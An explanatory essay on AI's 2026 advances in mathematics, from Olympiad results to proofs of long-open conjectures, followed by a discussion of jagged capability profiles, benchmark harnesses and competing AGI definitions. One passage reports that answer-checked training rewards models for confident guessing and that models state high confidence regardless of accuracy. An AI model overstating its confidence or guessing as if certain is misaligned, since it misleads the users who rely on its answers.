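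In the 1640s Blaise Pascal built a machine that could add and subtract, but three centuries later a skilled person could still beat an office calculator. In November 1946 the US Army newspaper Stars and Stripes staged a contest in Tokyo between Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, who used an abacus, and Thomas Wood, an American soldier with an electric calculator. Matsuzaki won four of the five rounds, losing only multiplication.

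The contest matched a champion against an ordinary machine whose operator had to key in every digit. The best machine, the electronic computer ENIAC, was already far ahead. Its builders had shown it to the press that February, and it could do about 5,000 additions a second.

Calculus came next. To integrate a formula, a student has to choose among many tricks, and the wrong one won't produce an answer. In 1961 James Slagle's program SAINT solved 84 of 86 integration problems, most of them from first-year examinations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 1970 Robert Risch had described a procedure that few people can carry out by hand. For a wide class of formulas, it either finds the integral or shows that no ordinary formula for it exists.

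Machines also began proving theorems early. In 1956, a program called the Logic Theorist proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. However, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) points out that it only reworked known results.

In 1976 a computer helped to prove a theorem that had not been proved before. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. As Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* notes, people worked out that checking cases would prove the theorem, and the computer checked them.

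In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. The conjecture was that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". EQP found the proof by deriving one equation from another for about eight days. It had solved a problem that good mathematicians had failed to solve, but it could do nothing except manipulate equations.

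### From school problems to the Olympiad

Language models were poor at mathematics at first, though narrow programs had mastered arithmetic and calculus decades earlier. In 2021 OpenAI tested a model on simple word problems. It scored 55%, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Two years later the company's best model passed that test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance test.

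The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder. Teenagers from around the world get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth 7 points each. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof, solved four and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in under 20 seconds, while AlphaProof took up to three days to solve the other three.

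AlphaProof learned by trial and error, much as DeepMind's Go programs did. Those programs could rely on the rules of Go to decide who had won, while AlphaProof relied on Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The team had too few problems written in Lean for it to practise on, so they trained another network to translate a million from ordinary language. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove the mistranslated problems.

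At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The models kept to the contestants' time limits and worked in ordinary language, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Five of the teenage contestants got full marks, so the best humans were still ahead.

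Researchers had already prepared harder tests. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems by professional mathematicians, with answers a program can check. At its release in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd reports that models had reached 94% by September.

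### Points one unit apart

Unlike contest problems, open problems have no known answer. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model settled one that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart.

SBS's *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026) explains that nine points evenly spaced in a line can form 8 pairs that are one unit apart, while nine in a square grid can form 12. Larger grids can form more of these pairs if the unit is longer than one grid step. In a 25-by-25 grid, 1,200 pairs of points are one step apart, but 2,848 are a distance of five steps apart. Those five steps can run along a row or column, or diagonally between points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid until five steps equal one unit puts all 2,848 pairs one unit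 apart.

Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better than such grids. He conjectured that, for any ε above zero, however small,

number of pairs among n points < n^(1 + ε), once n is large enough

The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more than n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. These arrangements contradict the conjecture for any positive ε smaller than δ.

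Most people who had worked on the problem shared Erdős's belief and tried to prove it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's full output, wrote that the model often succeeds by persisting with approaches that a person might dismiss as not worth the time. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* reports that mathematicians then found the key argument in a long transcript and rewrote it as a shorter proof. Within a week, other researchers had used the same technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

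The new model may not have been much better than models that were already publicly available. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. Finding a counterexample is easier when one knows that it exists, so this doesn't prove that the public model would have found it without that knowledge. But it suggests that part of the advance came from trying a capable model on the right problem.

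### From July to November 2026

The next well-known problem to be settled was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns sets of polynomial formulas that turn some numbers into others. According to the conjecture, if a set passes a certain test from calculus, other polynomial formulas can always undo it. A single set that passes the test but turns two different inputs into the same output is enough to refute this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented one in July after a weekend's work with AI, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Anyone with algebra software can check the example.

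The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is to determine whether the equations for moving fluids can lead from a smooth flow to infinite speed. In September OpenAI proved that they can if a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Its AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that a mathematician collaborating with someone at Anthropic thought OpenAI's model might have used his unpublished results, which OpenAI denies. Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות* reports that critics objected to the special force. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI, proved that the speed can become infinite without an outside force.

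On 6 October OpenAI published more than 700 papers on 372 problems across mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved only about 6% of them. The company did not publish the list of failures, which would have shown where the model was weak.

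Some of the October papers had errors, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) put the figure at 34%, or 127 results. By either count, people still had to check most of the results by reading them.

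On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table has a and b in its top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, both are sums of about 2.4 billion billion products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so no such shortcut exists. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, and three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

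### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was about prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Below one billion, the formula gives 50,849,235 and the true number is 50,847,534, an error of 1,701. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error for primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which for a billion is about 31,600. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

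One of OpenAI's October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which sets a weaker limit on the same error. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's model Claude. In his announcement, included in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he recalls thinking of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was therefore joint work, whereas OpenAI's agents found the proofs in the October papers on their own.

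Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to read in full. But if Lean accepts every step, people need only confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no assumptions and that the checking software works. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, confirmed the proof the next day. They ran several checkers built in different ways, in case one had a fault, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Others have since cut the proof to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000 (Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*).

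Few people know enough mathematics to have put this proof together. SBS sorted the files by subject and found that 0.5% of the material was analytic number theory, the field to which the problem traditionally belongs, and 23% was algebraic and arithmetic geometry.

### Was 2026 a discontinuity?

Language models took about five years to go from the level of a primary school child to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. Chess programs took roughly four decades to go from beginner to champion. Crossing the range of human ability quickly does not require a sudden jump, because progress could have been fast all along.

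The best evidence for a jump is a count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, people and AI systems resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. Subtracting the six months from those 34 years gives a discontinuity of more than 33 years, which is moderate on AI Impacts' scale.

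The size depends on how many problems mathematicians used to solve per year:

| Assumption about earlier progress | Problems solved per year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| The count is complete | Fewer than 0.94 | More than 33.5 years |
| The count misses half of the earlier solutions | Fewer than 1.9 | More than 16.5 years |
| Every year was as good as the best one | 4 | 7.5 years |

The comparison only works if djbinder's list includes problems solved before 2026, and it does, with as many as four from a single year. The list may still favour recent solutions, because papers stop discussing a problem as open once someone solves it. A problem solved in 1994 therefore had less time to collect mentions than one that stayed open until 2026. But the list would have to miss more than two-thirds of the earlier solutions to bring the jump below ten years.

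A different ranking also shows a surge. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which matters more. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October papers alone included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500. The models' judgments of importance are questionable, but this ranking doesn't depend on how often papers mention a problem.

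A sudden rise in solved problems need not mean a sudden rise in ability. Open problems are the ones people have failed to solve, so a system slightly worse than the best mathematicians may solve almost none of them. Suppose a model's ability rises steadily by 10 points a year, the best mathematicians are at 100, and 300 open problems are spread evenly between 100 and 130. The model solves none of them in the ten years it takes to climb from 0 to 100, then solves 100 a year. The companies also tried thousands of problems at once, and OpenAI published hundreds of results on a single day.

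Progress on Erdős's own problems looks less abrupt. He left more than a thousand, many of them obscure, and Bloom keeps a public list. In Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the share marked as resolved has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the first snapshot. People were already working through the list before AI contributed much. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved", though Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier and their solutions were only rediscovered. Bloom's list has many problems that few people had seriously tried, so solutions could come gradually as models improved, whereas the most-discussed problems had already resisted much effort.

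### Did test scores predict it?

AI models reached the level of schoolchildren in 2021, did well on a college entrance test in 2023, and won silver at the Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so solving them didn't necessarily mean that AI would do well in research.

In February 2026, mathematicians set up a more direct test called First Proof. Eleven of them contributed ten research problems they had solved but not published, so no model could have seen the answers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said at the time that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap" (Harvard Gazette, *When you do the math, humans still rule*, 2026). In a second round later that year, four AI systems between them got passing grades on seven of ten problems (Johnson, *For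 centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

Even experts who followed these tests expected slower progress. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that models could solve roughly contest-level problems. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) calls that view obsolete by May. In August, *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier and Rafi, 2026) still described AI as nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in about 2035. Thezvi cautions that many of them seldom update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than their forecasts showed.

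The scores therefore showed the direction of progress, but almost nobody used them to predict the right year. Part of the error was in forecasting the scores themselves. Models reached nearly three times the FrontierMath score Todd had forecast, three months early. People were surprised in 2026 both because known abilities turned out to be enough for open problems and because those abilities had grown faster than a well-informed optimist expected.

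### What mathematicians still do better

Mathematicians are still better than machines at explaining why a result is true. OpenAI's October papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems in a reasonable time. The proof had been machine-checked in Lean. But Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI's help. Its central construction looked to her like "alien craziness", and it used earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply.

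Mathematicians have understood some AI results quickly, such as Alpöge's Jacobian counterexample, which showed them that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A month later AI made enormous progress on Hadamard matrices, which are special tables of 1s and −1s, but left no indication of how. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, attributes such gaps in understanding to companies training models to find answers and not to help people understand them (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος).

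People also seem better than AI at choosing which problems to work on. It is easy to invent an open problem whose answer would teach nobody anything, such as finding a digit of pi far beyond those already calculated. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, compares the shortage of fruitful problems to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI scanners build an image from far fewer measurements. It began when people asked whether they needed all the measurements. The mathematician who wrote the essay, after 45 years in the field, doubts that current AI would have asked that question.

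No test measures how good a question is, so the claim of this advantage depends on mathematicians' own judgment, and only months earlier they underestimated AI's ability to solve problems. Some support comes from the blogger dynomight (2026), who estimates in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. Their work also includes thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising an argument until it is clear, and AI is still bad at some of these steps.

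## General-purpose models: above and below human level at once

For most of the history of AI, each task needed its own program, so progress on one usually did little for the others. A single language model can now write software, answer chemistry questions, translate and solve mathematical problems, and a new version often improves at all of these at once.

This breadth comes from the way developers train the models. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To finish "The train left at 9.40 and took 25 minutes, so it arrived at", it has to add 25 minutes to 9.40. To finish a sentence from a chemistry textbook, it has to know some chemistry. Predicting words is a single task, but doing it well takes knowledge of almost everything people write about. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas,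 a vice president at Google, therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

The range of tasks a machine can attempt is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for other tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 could attempt a wide range of language tasks after seeing a few examples, but was unreliable even at simple arithmetic.

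*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests on which models had overtaken human experts. Models typically went from well below the experts to at least their level in one to two years. In late 2023, for example, the best model scored 39% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while experts with doctorates scored 65%. Models passed the experts about a year later.

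Different programs overtook people at draughts, chess and Go over more than two decades. Since 2023, one kind of system has overtaken experts at science questions, competition mathematics and some programming tests. This fits the single-event view better, but the same systems remain worse than most people at some ordinary tasks.

### The jagged frontier

This unevenness got its usual name in 2023, from an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and others worked without AI. On 18 tasks that the researchers judged within the model's abilities, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and received higher ratings from graders.

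The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

The researchers called the boundary between what the model could and couldn't do a "jagged frontier", because it can do one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. Newer models can do much that GPT-4 could not, so the experiment is a poor guide to which tasks AI fails at now. But it shows how skilled people can misjudge a model with uneven abilities. After watching a model do difficult work well, a consultant has little reason to expect it to fail at something that looks no harder.

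### Why the profile is uneven

Language models need far more examples than people do. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, according to Margondai and colleagues. Training this way works best on subjects that people have already written a lot about. Programmers have published vast amounts of code and long discussions of its errors, but few people write down how to tell whether a sofa will fit through a door.

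Developers then give the models extra practice on problems whose answers a program can check, using the same kind of trial and error that trained AlphaProof. This works well for mathematics and software, where checking is easy. It is much harder to use for giving advice or choosing a research question, because no program can reliably mark the result. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more uneven, though they did not test this.

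Practice of this kind can also teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A model that is only 20% sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know. Margondai and colleagues cite researchers who argue that such scoring rewards confident guesses. They also cite a 2024 study in which models usually said they were 80% to 100% confident, regardless of how accurate they were.

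Memory is another weakness. Someone who learns a colleague's name on Monday will probably know it on Friday. A language model normally stops learning before people start using it, so a conversation leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers can train it further, but this tends to damage what it learned before. Instead, they let it save notes and read very long texts.

In early 2026, Stanford HAI reported that models still struggled to find several matching pieces of information in a very long document. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of this skill with texts about as long as several books, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 73.8%. The test does not measure whether a model can get better at a job over six months, which is a different skill.

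Models also learn less than people from what they see. They have difficulty with analogue clocks, for example, and they learn less from video. In a test that Stanford HAI describes, human experts scored 33.1 percentage points higher on a set of questions after watching an educational video. GPT-4o gained the most of any model, 15.6 points, and about a third of the models did worse after watching. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

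### Scores and human baselines

Stanford HAI's AI Index plots the best model's score on eleven tests as a percentage of the human baseline. By 2025, models had matched or passed people at classifying images, understanding English and answering exam questions on many subjects. They had reached or come close to the baseline on graduate-level science, competition mathematics and questions that combine text with images. They were still behind at using a computer and at fixing real software, but their score on the software test had risen from about 60% to nearly 100% of the baseline in a year.

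The next table adds results from newer models. The scores come from Stanford HAI, Margondai and colleagues, Morris and colleagues, and OpenAI. Some cover different versions or subsets of a test, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Test | People | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 65% (experts) | 39% (2023) | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 98.5% |
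| ARC-AGI-2, harder visual puzzles | 62% of attempts | Under 5% (2025) | 95.0% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | About 72% | 66.3% (early 2026) | 72.6% on a newer test |
| Video-MMMU, learning from videos | 74.4% | 66% (2025) | – |

The largest change is on ARC-AGI-2, whose designers chose unfamiliar puzzles so that memorised knowledge would be of little help. The best commercial systems were far below people on it at the end of 2025, but nine months later GPT-6 Astra was far above people. The OSWorld row is less informative because the human baseline comes from the older test, while the newer one has different tasks and gives credit for partly finished work.

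These tests probably make models look more broadly capable than they are. The AI Index includes only tasks that have a structured scoring method, and these are often the tasks developers can most easily train a model on. Skills that nobody can score are therefore missing from the chart and from much of the training.

Which people a machine is compared with matters as much here as it did for ImageNet. In one study that Margondai and colleagues describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. But the cases were unusually hard, the doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search the internet or consult colleagues. The result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a specialist who could do both.

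A high score on one test and a low score on another don't show that a model is uneven unless we know how people do on the same tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office work. Almost everyone would fail the mathematics test, so the first score is clearly superhuman. The second would also be above human level if office workers averaged 30% on AutomationBench, but far below it if they averaged 95%.

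### A measure of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose putting different tests on one scale by converting a model's score on each test to a z-score. They subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person, which would put it ahead of about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

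Some z-scores would be enormous, because a computer can be thousands of times better than people at a task such as multiplication. To stop one such task from swamping the rest, the team limits every score to a range from −C to C, and suggests 3 as a value for C:

clipped z-score = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation, but never below −C or above C

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's clipped z-scores across all the tasks:

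J = √(average of (clipped z-score − model's mean clipped z-score)²)

A model has an index of 0 if it is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task, however large that amount is. The highest possible index is C, for a model that is at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the other half.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME is a mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles.

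| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8 | 41% | 75% |
| AIME z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99, for mathematics and (41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8, or −1.02, for puzzles. Both are about 1.50 from their mean of about 0.49, so the index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more at puzzles than at mathematics, and its index fell to 0.91.

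Two tasks prove very little, as the team acknowledges by calling the example simplified. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between a model's two scores. If the team had added a third task at which both models were two standard deviations below people, the index would have been 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would have appeared slightly more jagged.

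The index also depends on how hard the tests are. A model with perfect scores on both AIME and ARC-AGI-1 would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and its index would be 0.47 rather than 0 because ARC-AGI-1 leaves less room above the average person's score. The two human averages also come from different groups. People qualify for AIME by doing well in an earlier competition, so the average contestant is much better at mathematics than most people.

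Even an imperfect index could be useful if someone calculated it from many tasks over several years. Morris and colleagues suspect that very jagged systems are more likely to work alongside people, who can fill the gaps. They think a smooth system might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. They offer no employment data to support this hypothesis.

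### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how close models are to AGI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
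|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's, but both models scored zero for storing new memories. The tasks for that ability include remembering the gist of a story and consistently following a user's preferences over time. The score for retrieving memories also did not improve, partly because it reflects how often a model makes up facts.

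A model gets no extra credit here for being better than an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so solving open problems, as AI did in 2026, would not have raised its total. In DeepMind's measure, by contrast, better mathematics keeps raising a model's z-score up to the limit, and makes the model look more jagged if its other skills stay the same.

The total depends heavily on how one combines the scores. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though a person who couldn't form new memories would be unable to hold most jobs. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both that model and GPT-5 a total of zero.

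Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that every such total is arbitrary. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and see no neutral way to weight those goals and environments. On their view, Yudkowsky's line from a mouse to Einstein and beyond has no single correct order, at least for minds as different as people and machines. They also warn against concluding that a machine lacks general ability from one foolish mistake, or that it has it from one brilliant answer.

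Their argument weakens the idea that AI's overall intelligence will pass ours at some moment, because there may be no overall quantity to pass. It doesn't rule out a date after which machines are better at every task people care about. A system that is better at all of them would rank higher however the tasks were weighted.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores for the same model with the same setting for how much it reasons.

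ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then reach the goal. A language model can't play directly, so testers use a program that shows it the screen, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. With the standard program, the model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

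| Reasoning effort | Standard software | OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With OpenAI's software and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard software and maximum effort.

For a comparison with people, the higher score seems fairer, because human players can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With OpenAI's software and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels. The standard software is better for comparing companies, since every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI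 should be able to solve the games with the standard software.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard software. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that software, which is still eight times Sol's score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled Sol's scores. So the software made a large difference to both models, but it doesn't explain why Astra did so much better than Sol.

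ARC Prize called the result a step change but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which much of what people do lacks. The two scores also show that a weakness can disappear without anyone improving the model. If a system is below human level on some task only because it lacks a memory, a change to the surrounding program could suddenly take it above human level.

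### Has AGI arrived?

Several people have tried to say when AI reached human level. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had trained them to do. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues also answered yes.

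Chen and colleagues argue that people demand more of machines than of one another, since nobody has to be free of errors or master every subject to be called intelligent. According to Johnson's summary, their comment sets out three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 experiment judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans. The next is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an Olympiad. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. The team judged that models had reached the first two levels. The mathematical results later in 2026 are arguably a start on the third.

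Philosophers raised objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the blog Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that good answers alone can't prove intelligence, since a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible question would give the same answers without any intelligence. When a person answers well, part of our evidence that they are intelligent is that a human brain produced the answer. This is a serious objection to calling the machines intelligent. It matters less to whether they have surpassed people, because a table that did a job better than people would still have surpassed them at that job.

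Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the comment. It defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, yet it dismisses as human-centred bias the objection that some of those tasks involve controlling a body. If controlling a body counts as cognitive, household robots show that machines are still far from meeting the definition.

The most prominent declarations of AGI came from people who sell AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman personally thought that Astra qualified, but *AI is now superior to humans* (Goldstuck) notes that OpenAI's launch page made no such claim. Days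 earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best (*GPT-6 Astra*, Hindustan Times).

That weekend Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". In the same post, he mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra and another 400,000 on the way (The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*). He had declared the arrival of AGI before, and had recently said that the term doesn't matter (TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*). The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and said that Astra did not meet conventional definitions of AGI (Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

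The answer depends on the definition:

| Definition of AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Can do an open-ended range of tasks without specific training | Reached by 2023, according to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do | Reached by February 2026, according to Chen and colleagues |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No formal declaration, though Brockman thinks Astra is AGI |
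| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, according to Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | ARC Prize does not claim it for Astra |

### The contract with Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company since 2019, and AGI could end or change Microsoft's rights under their partnership. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

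In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been reached. Microsoft secured access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any models that reached AGI. OpenAI announced at the time that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

On 27 April 2026, the companies replaced that condition with an end date. The payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI (2026)). Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, confirms that this removed the AGI clause. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, the declaration no longer affected these payments.

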